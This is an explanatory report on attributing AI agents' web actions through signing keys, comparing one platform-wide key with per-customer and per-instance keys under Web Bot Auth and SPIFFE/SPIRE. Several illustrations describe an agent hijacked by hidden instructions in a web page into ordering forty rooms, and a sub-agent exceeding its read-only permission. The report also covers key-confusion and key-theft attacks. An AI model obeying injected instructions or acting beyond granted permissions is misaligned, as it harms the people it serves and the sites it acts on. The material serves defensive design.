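# Attributing an AI agent's action to a specific deployment: per-instance versus per-platform signing keys

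## What a signature on an agent's action proves

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, and other software carries them out. Many agents run on a platform, a company or service that operates agents for many customers. A website operator who receives a request from such an agent cannot rely on the name in the request, because anyone can claim to be a well-known platform's agent. A digital signature partly solves this problem. It is a piece of data attached to the request that only a holder of a particular secret key could have computed. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth checks such signatures against published keys.

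How much an outsider can learn from a signature depends on who holds the key. If all of a platform's agents share one key, the outsider learns which platform acted but not which customer's agent. If every running copy of an agent has its own key, the outsider can identify the specific copy, but the platform must issue, track and retire a very large number of keys. The difference matters most after something has gone wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the investigators' task as finding out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. Signatures help a good deal with identifying the system, but much less with establishing whose authority it was acting under.

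### Key pairs, signing and verifying

Signing rests on a key pair, two mathematically linked values. The signer keeps one half secret; this is the signing key. The other half, the public key, can go to anybody. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the specification for US federal agencies, sets out the procedure. The signer's software first runs the message through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest. It then computes the signature from the digest and the signing key, and sends the message and the signature together. The verifier, the party that receives the request, computes the digest afresh and runs a check with the public key. If a single character of the message has changed on the way, the digest comes out different and the check fails. It also fails if the signature came from some other signing key. (EdDSA,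 one of the three methods that NIST approves, takes the whole message without the preliminary digest. For the verifier the result is the same.)

A hotel can check a signature from a platform it has never dealt with. It can later give the signed request to a third party, such as a court, which can repeat the check. A shared password provides no such evidence, because either the hotel or the platform could have used it.

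A successful check does not show who owns the key. NIST calls the mathematical check "verification" and uses "validation" for verification plus assurance about the key and its owner. Without that assurance, NIST observes, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature would still verify. The verifier therefore needs a trustworthy statement that ties the public key to a name. This can be a certificate, in which a certification authority trusted by both sides signs a statement containing the public key and the owner's identity. A key directory, which is a published list of a signer's public keys, can serve the same purpose. Whoever vouches for the owner should also make the applicant prove possession of the signing key. Otherwise an impostor could register somebody else's public key and claim that person's messages.

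### The parties, and who holds the key

Suppose a travel agency uses an agent to book hotel rooms. One company trained the language model, and the travel agency is a customer of the platform that runs the agent. The agent as the agency has configured it, with its instructions, tools and permissions, is a deployment. The deployment may run as dozens of copies at once, and each copy, from start to end, is an instance. The traveller who wants a room is the end user. The verifier is the hotel's website, or a service that does the checking for the hotel.

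*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes similarly between the model, the configured agent and the running process, and warns that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions. Two deployments of the same model are identical at the model level even if they behave differently, and one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards, about identifiers in OAuth, a common standard for granting software access to an account. Engineers have not always been clear whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

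The model normally holds no signing key. It produces text, and the surrounding software reads that text, recognises an instruction to act, builds the request and has it signed, often by a separate component. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that interact with one another, in which the signing key is kept in a trusted kernel around the agent that the application logic cannot access. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that hold an agent's credentials and can make the outgoing call themselves, so that the agent never has a secret to leak.

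This is sound security practice, and it means the signature records what the software sent, not what the model was "trying" to do or what any person wanted. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a hotel's web page, and the model follows them and orders forty rooms. The software builds the request, the signing component signs it, and the hotel's check succeeds, although neither the travel agency nor the traveller wanted the rooms. Under *InterSAGE*, the attacker could not rewrite log entries that the kernel had signed before the break-in, but the kernel would go on signing new ones. Otsuka and colleagues find the same gap in every current mechanism. Each authenticates the container but not the content, so a correctly authenticated agent can still step outside its mandate a moment later.

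### From a request to a responsible person

An investigator must establish five links to trace a signed request to a person or company. Cryptography alone proves only the link from the request to the key.

| Link | What supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request to key | The signature check | A broken algorithm or faulty software |
| Key to key holder | A certificate or key directory | The issuer registered the wrong owner, or a thief has a copy of the key |
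| Key holder to instance | The platform's key-to-instance record, a log of which instance held or used which key, and when | The log is missing, wrong or falsified |
| Instance to deployment | The platform's record of which configuration it started | As above |
| Deployment to customer | Account, contract and payment records | A false name or a hijacked account |

The customer may have been acting for someone else. If the travel agency's client gave the order, only the agency's records will show it.

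Signatures can protect the record-based links from tampering, but they can't prove that the links are true. When a platform signs a statement that a key belongs to a particular instance, the verifier knows that someone with the platform's key signed it and that it hasn't changed since. The statement's truth still depends on the platform's bookkeeping. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats auditability as a separate principle from traceable identity and seeks tamper-evident logs from which authorised parties can reconstruct what an agent did. It also relays a warning from Google that the logs themselves become targets for attack.

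*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, divides the path similarly. A signature, or a credential that the agent presents with the action, ties the action to the agent, and separate identity records tie the agent to a person. The paper adds that signing protects the innocent, because nobody can attribute an action to a person whose agent's key never signed it. This protection holds only while nobody else can use the key. NIST notes that a party which generates a key pair for someone else knows the private key, and that others must trust it not to impersonate the owner. A platform that generates keys for its instances could therefore sign as any of them, and a customer who disputes an action may well raise this possibility.

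### Three claims that people run together

A valid signature on an agent's action proves that nobody has altered the message since it was signed and that a holder of the signing key signed it. No signature scheme can establish who is to blame for the action, though discussions of signed actions tend to merge that claim with the other two.

The technical term "non-repudiation" sounds like a legal finding, which makes it easy to treat attribution as liability. NIST defines it as assurance, which a third party can confirm, that data came from a specific entity in possession of the private key. NIST's entities include devices and processes as well as people and organisations, so a signing component in a data centre qualifies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, nonetheless moves directly from "clear attribution of actions" to "non-repudiable liability chains", with a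 signature on every tool call as the means. Such signatures would make it hard for a platform to deny that its key was used, but legal responsibility depends on other facts, such as who configured the agent, who instructed it and who failed to take care. A signature also does not show that an action was proper. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) starts from the premise that signatures and logs cannot prove in advance that an action will be correct, safe or compliant. It proposes that the agent attach a mathematical proof that the action meets stated constraints, but such a proof covers only the constraints that someone has managed to state.

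*Who Is Signing?* (Hardman, 2026) uses an example from aviation to explain why control of a key proves so little. A captain hands the controls to a trainee for thirty seconds. One airline owns the aircraft, a sister airline sold the tickets, and both belong to a parent company. A lawyer, a regulator, a passenger and an insurer may each give a different answer when asked who is flying the plane, and each answer may be reasonable, because control, authority, responsibility and attribution "overlap but do not coincide".

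The roles in the booking example are divided in the same way. The platform's signing component controls the key, the travel agency supplied the authority to book, the traveller supplied the purpose, and the hidden text on the web page may have supplied the particular order. Hardman advises replacing "who is signing?" with narrower questions, including who controlled the key, what role the key was used in, and what authority links the signer to an accountable principal. His argument is conceptual and he offers no data, but he observes that most systems hide their internal rules behind a single key, which bears directly on the choice of keys. An organisation may require approvals and enforce limits before anything is signed, yet from outside the result is "indistinguishable from a lone script with a leaked secret".

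Hardman wants the chain of delegation open to inspection. But Flanagan points out that identifiers that let different services connect an agent's activities can reveal private facts about its user, such as a medical condition or a search for a new job. Software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user. A key that traces a request to one instance therefore does not have to include a customer's name, and the platform can keep the link between instance and customer in its own records until someone has good reason to ask for it.

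### The candidate set

The candidate set is the set of instances that could have produced a given signature. If it has *N* equally likely members, the remaining uncertainty about which one signed is log₂ *N* bits. Each bit represents one yes-or-no question that halves the set, so there are three bits of uncertainty with eight candidates and none with one.

The rest of this report uses an invented platform as its example. It has 1,000 customers and 30,000 instances running at any one time. An instance runs for 20 minutes on average and sends 10 signed requests a minute, or about 200 in total. The platform therefore signs 300,000 requests a minute and must start 1,500 new instances a minute to keep 30,000 running. The size is realistic. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude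 now leads a quarter of work*).

| Arrangement | Candidates at a given moment | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Platform key: one for all agents on the platform | 30,000 | about 15 bits |
| Customer key: one for all of a customer's agents | 30 on average | about 5 bits |
| Instance key: one for each instance | 1 | 0 bits |

Giving each of a thousand customers its own signing key removes ten of the fifteen bits of uncertainty about which instance acted. Removing the last five requires a separate key for each instance, which means 30,000 keys at any moment and 1,500 new ones every minute.

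These figures describe what an outsider can infer from the signature alone. If the platform keeps a good key-to-instance record, it can narrow 30,000 candidates to one even with a single platform key, but the outsider has to ask the platform and believe the answer. The figures also hold only if the outsider knows when the software made the signature. If the time is uncertain by an hour, every instance that ran during that hour is a candidate, and under a platform key the number of candidates grows to 30,000 plus 60 × 1,500, or 120,000.

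The average of 30 instances per customer key may also be misleading, because customers differ in size. Suppose ten large customers run 1,500 instances each and the other 990 share the remaining 15,000. The average is still 30, but half of all requests come from customers with 1,500 candidate instances each, which leaves between 10 and 11 bits of uncertainty about which instance acted. For a customer that runs one instance at a time, a customer key is as precise as an instance key.

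The last row's count of one candidate is correct only if the key exists in just one place. Otsuka and colleagues point out that copies of a container image or an access key are cryptographically indistinguishable. If an instance key leaks, or a second instance starts from an image that contains the key, both holders can produce equally valid signatures, and the verifier will still count one candidate when there are two. Deliberate sharing is also common. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. These are secret strings sent with a request, not signing keys, but sharing them likewise makes it harder to tell one agent from another.

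## Signing with one key for the whole platform

In the simplest arrangement, the platform signs every request with a single key, whichever customer's agent made it. The main protocol for this on the web is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is now turning it into a standard.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September 2026 version of the protocol. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The draft is behind schedule. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page gave April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the steering group that approves standards, but the working group adopted the draft only on 1 September, according to its document history (IETF, 2026). Some of the delay may come from disagreement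 about the purpose. At a session in November 2025, three participants pushed back on the documents and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The protocol was still a draft after the IETF met again in San Francisco in the week of 16 November 2026. The September version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

### How a verifier checks a request

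Suppose the travel agency's agent asks the hotel's website for a list of available rooms. The platform's software adds three headers, which are labelled lines sent with a web request.

| Header | Content |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The URL at which the platform publishes its public keys |
| Signature-Input | The parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which its validity begins and ends, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth" |
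| Signature | The signature itself |

The key identifier is a hash of the public key, so anyone who has the key can recompute it.

The hotel's server reads the URL and fetches the key directory from a fixed path on that site. The directory often lists the dates when each key is valid. The server picks the key whose hash matches the identifier in the request and uses it to check the signature. It then keeps a copy of the directory so it doesn't have to fetch it again for every request.

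Meunier and Major want verifiers to distinguish three results. A request is verified if everything matches and invalid if a check fails. It is unverified if the server could not get the information it needed, for instance because the directory was offline, so that result does not prove bad intent.

The server must look up the URL and the key together. An attacker could publish a public key at his own URL and make an ordinary request, after which the hotel's server stores the key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but name the platform's URL in it. If the server searches its stored keys by identifier alone, it will find the attacker's key, verify the signature, and log the request as the platform's. The platform can't detect this, because nobody fetches its directory.

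At the November 2025 session, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related risk that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own URL. An impostor gains little, because he can't sign new requests without the signing key, and he can't relabel the platform's requests because the signature covers the URL. Meunier and Major still recommend that the directory's server sign its response with each key on the list, to show that the holders of the keys put the list together.

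### What the signature covers

A conforming signature need only cover the name of the website receiving the request, the Signature-Agent entry and the details in Signature-Input. It can leave out the action requested, the page and the content of any form.

A signature that covers only the minimum is weaker evidence, because anyone who obtains the agent's signed request for a list of rooms can attach the same signature to an order for forty rooms. The order will pass the check until the signature expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but the hotel and any filtering service in front of its website can read it. If the hotel showed such an order to a court, it would prove only that the platform had signed something for the hotel's website that day, because the hotel could have assembled the order itself.

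A platform can close the gap by also signing the request's method (whether it fetches or submits something), the path of the page and a digest of the content. The draft leaves these optional. Most automated requests only fetch pages, and requiring a digest would force the software to wait until all the content is ready before sending any of it. For agents that buy things, signing these extra parts seems worthwhile.

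### One URL counts as one signer

Web Bot Auth identifies a signer by the URL of its key directory, not by the key, so adding keys does not necessarily give finer control. Meunier and Major chose the URL so that a signer can replace its keys without losing its history. The platform adds a new key to the directory and later removes the old one, and websites continue to recognise the same signer. Meunier and Major expect sites to log, limit, allow or block URLs as they now do with network addresses. Six of the eight use cases they list need only the URL, including rate limits, access control and the grouping of logs.

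Suppose the platform gives each of its 1,000 customers a separate key but publishes all the keys in one directory. The hotel's log will show a different key identifier for each customer, which helps an investigation, but a block or rate limit on the URL will still apply to the entire platform. The hotel could write a rule against one key identifier, but the rule would stop working as soon as the platform replaced that key, and the protocol would not connect the old key with the new one.

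| Set-up | Candidate set for one signature | Who suffers from a block on the URL |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one URL | 30,000 instances | All 1,000 customers |
| 1,000 customer keys, one URL | 30 instances on average | All 1,000 customers |
| 1,000 customer keys, 1,000 URLs | 30 instances on average | One customer |

A platform can give customers separate URLs in two ways. By default, the directory sits at a reserved path, and each host name can have only one, so every customer needs its own host name, such as travel.platform.example. The draft also lets a signer point directly to a key file at any path, so one host can hold many files. Verifiers ignore anything after a question mark in such a URL, because otherwise a signer could invent any number of identities for a single file. The default method has the advantage that the reserved path ties the keys to a domain name. A site needs that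 domain name to match an agent against the rules in its robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may visit.

The protocol would even allow one key under a thousand URLs, because several domains may publish the same key and the verifier checks the URL and key together. A platform could therefore give each customer a separate URL, so that customers can be blocked individually, while protecting only one private key. But anyone who stole that key could sign under any of the thousand URLs.

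Such reuse would go against the draft's advice. Meunier and Major write that each automated client should use a unique key pair, to ensure attribution and make replacement easier. An implementer who wants sites to tell two agents apart should give them separate keys and separate directories. The draft also lists "sharing one signing key across unrelated agents or purposes" as a practice to avoid.

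The draft's advice uses "should", which in IETF documents marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so a platform with a single key for everybody can still conform. The draft also doesn't define one automated client, which could be the platform's browser service, one customer's deployment or a single instance. The introduction refers to a key owned by the bot's provider, and the group's charter aims to authenticate a client as belonging to a company or developer, or as part of a product. A platform key fits that aim but not the advice on unrelated agents, since a travel agency and a price-comparison firm that use the same platform are otherwise unrelated.

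### Amazon's AgentCore Browser

Amazon's AgentCore Browser is a web browser that runs in Amazon's data centres and is operated by customers' agents. On 30 October 2025, the service began signing requests, as a preview, with one key for the whole service. The aim was to spare agents CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to keep programs out. Early on, Amazon encountered the problem of unrelated customers sharing a key.

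On the same day, Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) reported that AgentCore Browser intended to move to customer-specific keys "once the protocol matures". Cloudflare and similar companies would then see signatures from each AgentCore customer, rather than from the service as a whole. The post adds that this would not identify individual users.

Amazon does not appear to have made the move by June 2026. *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth*, a page in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still described the feature as a preview at that time. Customers turned signing on with a single setting and could not supply or choose a key. According to the page, a successful check confirms that a request comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The page does not mention customer keys. Since Amazon tied the change to the protocol's maturity, slow progress at the IETF may be part of the reason.

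Another obstacle is finding the keys. A filtering company can register one Amazon key by hand, but not one for every Amazon customer. Cloudflare therefore proposed a registry, which is a plain list of URLs, each leading to a signer's keys. Anyone may publish one, and a website can import it much as it would a list of network addresses. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) developed the idea into an IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. Kirazci works for Amazon and the other two work for Cloudflare. Each entry leads to a card on which the signer can give its name, a contact address, its purpose and the traffic a site should expect. For the invented platform, a registry of customer URLs would have 1,000 lines. It would also reveal the platform's customers, though the draft allows a registry to require a login where its contents are sensitive. Signers write their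 own cards, so a registry helps a site find a key but gives it little reason to trust the key's owner.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reported in 2026 that Google also uses a shared URL to sign some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user prompts it. Google leaves the other requests unsigned and advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks. A site that blocked the URL would therefore stop only the signed requests.

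### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare groups signers into a still larger class. It had long kept a list of "verified bots", such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines, each of which works for a single owner. Agents fit that list poorly because many different people direct them. Lee, in *The age of agents*, announced a separate class of "signed agents" in August 2025. A member must meet three conditions:

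- An end user, not a single company, generally directs the agent.
- The infrastructure or remote browser that the agent uses signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and Cloudflare checks the signatures.
- The agent complies with Cloudflare's policy for the class.

The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and the remote browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The signature in the second condition comes from the infrastructure, so membership doesn't identify the user or customer behind a request. Lee also announced that Cloudflare's larger clients would be able to write rules for signed agents as a group. A site that used such a rule to block Browserbase would also block the other members.

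In one of Lee's examples, a separate key helps give two streams of traffic from the same machinery different standing with websites. Cloudflare sells a remote browser, Browser Rendering, which many people use for many purposes. It does not qualify as a verified bot. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which examines web pages, runs on that same browser but does qualify, because one known owner directs it and it always uses its own signature. Cloudflare owns both services, however, so it did not need to investigate the owner. An outside customer of a platform would have to earn that standing from parties that don't already know it.

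### What a shared key costs the customers and the websites

Suppose one of the platform's customers uses its agents to test stolen passwords on the hotel's website. The hotel sees a valid signature from the platform and can block the platform's URL, but this stops the other 999 customers' bookings as well as the attack. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells a Cloudflare example in which an assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. A bank notices one client's password guessing but can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. A shop facing a disputed purchase cannot prove which client authorised it, because the shop dealt only with Ezra.

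A rate limit is less severe than a block, but it still lets one customer's traffic affect the others. If the hotel allows each signer 600 requests a minute, a customer with 60 instances sending ten requests a minute each will use up the platform's entire allowance. The hotel will then refuse requests from every other customer's agent. With a URL for each customer, the busy customer would use up only its own allowance.

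Because all customers share one reputation, a site can fail to block abusers or block well-behaved customers along with them. Suppose that all customers send equal traffic and that a site blocks any signer if more than 1% of its requests are abusive. If five of the 1,000 customers send only abusive requests, the platform's rate is 0.5% and the site blocks none of them. If 15 do, the rate is 1.5% and the site also blocks the 985 well-behaved customers. Customers also have little incentive to prevent abuse, because a careful customer improves the shared record by a thousandth at most, and the damage from a careless one is spread over everyone.

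A shared key also makes outsiders rely on the platform's account of events. If the hotel complains about an order, the platform might reply that a small shop's agent placed it. The hotel can't check this from the signature, which would be equally valid if any other customer's agent had placed the order. An honest platform with a good key-to-instance record, a platform that has lost its logs and a platform that is protecting a large client can all give the same answer. If ten customers account for half of the traffic, the platform has a real incentive to blame someone else when one of them is responsible.

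Giving each customer a separate key would not solve this problem if the platform held all the keys, because it could still sign with the wrong one. But the platform would have to choose a customer when it signed, before anyone had complained, whereas with a single platform key it can decide afterwards which customer to name.

Cloudflare now offers a partial remedy that does not change the signing key. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use a "hashed user ID", a scrambled form of the account's identifier, to act on one account behind a shared agent. According to Biometric Update, the feature is in early access and is part of a tool that monitors login and sign-up requests. It should therefore help the bank in the illustration more than a hotel that takes bookings from guests without an account.

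In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, made a broader proposal with four levels of identification that a website could require depending on the risk. At the first level, the site can judge only the agent. At the second, it can link a session's requests to one instance, and at the third, it can use a stable identifier to link one user's requests across sessions. The fourth uses an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government document or World ID, so Tools for Humanity has a commercial interest in that level. Operators would have to act against users whom sites report, much as email providers act on spam reports, and Cloudflare plans to require evidence of this before it grants verified status. The partners have given no timetable. If the platform assigns the identifier, the site must still trust the platform to do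 so correctly. The IETF group will not address this problem, since its charter excludes authenticating end users and assigning reputation to particular bots.

### Why a platform might still choose one key

The first advantage of a shared key is easier set-up. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) says customers can start immediately, without registering with several filtering companies or managing verification infrastructure. Amazon generates the credentials, signs the requests and handles the registrations. If customers had their own keys and URLs, somebody would have to do that work for each of them, and a small firm with one agent would probably give up.

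The shared record penalizes careful customers for the faults of others, but it also helps new customers. If the travel agency had its own URL, the hotel's site would have no record of it, and a cautious site might refuse its requests or slow them down. Under the platform's URL, the agency has the platform's history from its first request.

A single key is easier to guard than many because the platform has only one secret to protect and can watch every use of it. If someone stole it, though, they could sign as the whole platform. Verifiers also need to fetch and store only one short directory for all 30,000 instances, well within the limits on file size and number of keys that they should set under the IETF draft.

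With one key for the whole platform, the site also knows whom to contact. Cloudflare requires a way to contact the operator of each bot on its verified list, and one company with a support desk and payment records is easier to reach than a thousand customers of unknown size. The company also has a strong reason to police its customers, since a block by a large site would affect all of them. This arrangement matches public expectations. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by the fraud-prevention firm SEON, cited by Biometric Update, 65% would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud.

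Finally, a platform key reveals little about the people the agents serve. The hotel cannot tell from the signatures whether two visits came from the same customer, and the platform does not have to publish a list of its clients. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could then use it to track that person. A customer key would come close to being tied to a person when the customer is a sole trader with one agent. The protection covers only the signature, so it matters more for someone whose agent is only reading pages than for a traveller who books a room and must still give the hotel a name and a payment card.

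## Giving each running instance its own key

An instance key identifies one running copy of an agent only while no other copy holds it. To keep the key exclusive to that copy, the platform must create it when the instance starts, check what software will receive it, certify it, replace it before it gets old, and destroy it when the instance stops. Operators of ordinary server software can already automate much of this with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running software a verifiable identity, and SPIRE, a system that implements it.

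### How SPIRE issues a key

A new instance has no secret to prove what it is. If the operator put one in the image, the file from which the platform starts every copy, every copy would share it. SPIRE avoids this by having other software examine the instance from outside. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server and a node agent that runs on every machine. The server signs certificates and keeps a list of registration entries, each of which pairs a name with the conditions a program must meet to receive it. The node agent, which involves no AI, deals with the server for the other programs on its machine.

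Attestation means checking evidence about what software is running and where. SPIRE does this first for the machine and then for the program. On Amazon's cloud, the node agent typically sends the server its machine's identity document, which the server asks Amazon to confirm. Elsewhere the proof may be a key in a security chip or a single-use token. The server then sends the node agent the registration entries that apply to its machine. The node agent generates key pairs for these entries, the server certifies the public keys, and the node agent stores the certificates.

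The second check begins when an instance requests its identity. The node agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process and look up its properties, such as its user account or the location of its program file. If these properties match an entry, the node agent gives the instance the stored certificate and private key.

The instance therefore doesn't make its own key. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, recommends generating keys inside the environment that will use them, to minimize the time they spend in a form that someone could move. Under SPIRE, whoever controls the node agent can sign as any instance on that machine. If one registration entry covers two copies on the same machine, both receive the same stored certificate and key, so an operator who wants a different key for each instance must register each copy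 separately.

Once it has the key, the instance can sign its requests. Many services use such keys only to open an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity. The hotel then knows who is at the other end but has no signed order to show a court. Sharif proposes signing every operation, with a timestamp and a one-time number so that a signed request can't be reused.

To check a SPIRE certificate, a verifier needs the server's root certificate. Programs on the platform receive it automatically, but an outside verifier, such as a hotel, doesn't. The platform must therefore give the hotel some other reason to trust the instance key, such as a statement signed with the platform key.

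### Renewal and destruction

SPIFFE keys are short-lived, and the software replaces them automatically before they expire, but the name in the certificate stays the same. An investigator therefore needs a log that records both the name, to recognize the same signer after a renewal, and the key, to identify which one made a given signature.

On the example platform, a typical instance runs for 20 minutes, so it never has to renew a one-hour certificate. But the certificate stays valid for 40 minutes after the instance ends, and anyone who copied the key could keep signing during that time. A shorter certificate lifetime reduces this risk but requires more renewals.

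When an instance ends, the platform should remove its registration entry. Red Hat's product documentation, *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager*, describes an add-on that does this on Kubernetes, a system for running many copies of programs across a group of machines. The add-on tracks what is running and creates, updates or deletes entries to match. Deleting an entry stops SPIRE from issuing new certificates for it, but does not cancel a certificate the instance already holds.

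The platform should also erase the private key from the instance's memory, the node agent's store and any backup. It should keep the public key and the record of which instance held the key pair. If the hotel produces a signed order in court a year later, the court will need the public key to check the signature and the record to identify the instance that signed it.

### Why identical copies share a name

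SPIFFE gives each "workload" a name, and defines a workload as a single piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose. A workload may consist of many running instances on many machines, so the term is closer to a deployment than to an instance. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity as showing which specific execution is communicating. SPIFFE can support identity at that level, but its definition of a workload does not require it.

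The default settings usually give all copies the same name. According to SPIFFE's *Identifiers*, the standard installation on Kubernetes builds a program's name from the organisation's domain, the section of the system in which the program runs, and the service account it runs under. The travel agency's booking agent might be named `spiffe://platform.example/ns/travel-agency/sa/booking-agent`. If the agency runs 30 copies under one account, all 30 have this name.

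*Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post by the software vendor Solo.io, argues that copies of a web service can share one identity because they are interchangeable, but copies of an AI agent cannot. In its hypothetical example, a bank runs four copies of a trading agent, and one starts buying cryptocurrency at three in the morning. The copies run the same code, but each has built up a different context from the data it has seen, and the auditors will want to know which one made the purchases. Telling copies apart also matters because each reads different web pages, so hidden instructions in a page may take over one copy and leave the others unaffected.

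The post suggests adding an instance part to the name, such as `/instance/001`. The operator must also change the conditions in the registration entries so that each entry matches only one copy; otherwise every copy would qualify for every name. The post also raises the question of how to write access rules for names that appear while the system is running. One answer is a rule that checks only the first part of the name, to cover all of a deployment's copies.

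SPIRE may still be a poor fit for very short-lived instances. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* explains that the company did not give each user a SPIFFE certificate because users come and go, while SPIRE manages certificates for long-lived programs that operators register at deployment. Instances that last 20 minutes also come and go, and whether SPIRE can keep up with them depends on how fast it can issue certificates.

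Copies that share a name may have different keys. If they run on different machines, each node agent generates its own keys, so a verifier that logs the public key can tell the copies apart until the next renewal. After that, the verifier can't use the shared name to match each new key to one of the 30 copies.

SPIRE also cannot distinguish between agents that run as tasks within a single process, as they do on some platforms. The operating system identifies only the process making the request, so all the agents in it get the same identity. To give each instance its own key, the platform must either start a separate process for each one or assign the keys within the shared process.

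### What counts as one instance

Sharif uses the strictest definition, in which an agent identity belongs to one running instance, and two copies of the same agent running at the same time must have distinct identities. Sharif also forbids transferring an identity to another instance without the issuer's consent. Otsuka and colleagues instead use "agent" for a configured deployment, whose identity typically lasts for a session or a task.

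The looser definitions suit access control, because a database owner usually wants to admit all the travel agency's agents or none of them. Sharif's definition suits an investigation. A platform can serve both purposes by naming the deployment and giving each instance its own key.

Sharif's rule about copies that run "at the same time" does not settle whether an agent that stops and restarts is still the same instance. The purpose of an instance key suggests that the platform should issue a new key if the old one could still be in use elsewhere.

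| Event | Which key to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program stops and starts again | A new key | The old process may have hung, and could still sign |
| The platform freezes the program in memory and later lets it continue | The same key, if still valid | Only one copy existed throughout |
| The platform saves the running program to a file and restores it | A new key | Someone could restore the same file twice |
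| The platform copies a running agent | A new key for the copy, before it signs anything | Both would otherwise sign with the same key |
| The agent moves to another machine | A new key | The original may still be running |
| The agent starts a sub-agent that sends its own requests | A separate key for the sub-agent | Its requests would otherwise look like the parent's |

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that change machines. When a coding session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent receives a new credential instead of a copy of the laptop's key.

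Under these rules, one agent may use a dozen keys in a week, although its customer sees a single agent. The key-to-instance record should therefore link the instances that worked on the same task. This matters most when an agent keeps its memory across restarts. If the agent read a hidden instruction on Monday and saved it in its notes, an instance started on Wednesday might carry it out, and an investigator who examined only Wednesday's instance would miss the cause.

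Sub-agents need a link to their parent as well as a key. Sharif proposes a delegation chain in which each agent signs a statement identifying the next agent, what it may do, when that permission expires, and the previous statement in the chain. No agent can pass on more authority than it has, and chains should stop at five steps by default. Suppose the travel agency's agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices and allows it only to read pages. If the sub-agent orders forty rooms, the hotel can see from the chain that the sub-agent signed the order and had no permission to place it. In Ganesan's design, each sub-agent's key must also pass attestation. But if a sub-agent uses its parent's key, the chain has no link for it, and the hotel won't know that it exists.

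### Copied, borrowed and stolen keys

When several instances start from an image that contains a key, a verifier may notice the key being used from two places at once, or after the instance should have ended. The first sign is unreliable on a platform whose instances all reach the internet through the same few addresses. The main remedy is to generate keys only after an instance starts, as SPIRE does, and to keep them out of images. This fails if someone saves an image of a running instance, because its key may be in memory.

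Ganesan proposes a counter that can reveal when a key has been copied. Each time an agent logs in to a website, it signs a number that must be higher than the last one the site received. Suppose someone copies the key when the counter stands at 50, and the original agent then logs in with 51. If the copy also continues from 50, it will sign 51 too, and the site will reject the repeated number and revoke the credential. A thief might jump ahead to 1,000, but then the original's next login would fail. A failed login shows that two copies exist, but not which is genuine. If only the thief ever returns to that site, no login fails and the copy goes undetected there.

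One agent can also use another's key when both run on the same machine. SPIFFE assumes that programs are isolated well enough to prevent this and leaves the isolation to the operator. The hotel can't detect the misuse, because the signature is valid and comes from the expected machine. The platform may find that the instance was idle when it supposedly signed the order.

Ganesan's remedy is a separate program, the Agent Authenticator, which holds the keys and signs only for processes it launched. Most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process asked for a signature, so this check depends on ordinary software, and anyone with administrator rights can defeat it.

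Many keys are easy to steal because the software can export them. SPIFFE's interface gives the private key to the instance, so an attacker who runs code there can copy the key and sign from another machine until the certificate expires. A key in secure hardware is safer because the hardware generates it and signs on request but never releases it. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding it to hardware in this way.

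Ganesan defines four levels of protection so that websites don't have to understand each manufacturer's hardware. At level 0, ordinary software holds the key. At level 2, dedicated secure hardware holds it, and at level 3 the hardware also isolates the agent's code from the rest of the machine. A website could accept any level for reading pages and require level 2 for publishing software.

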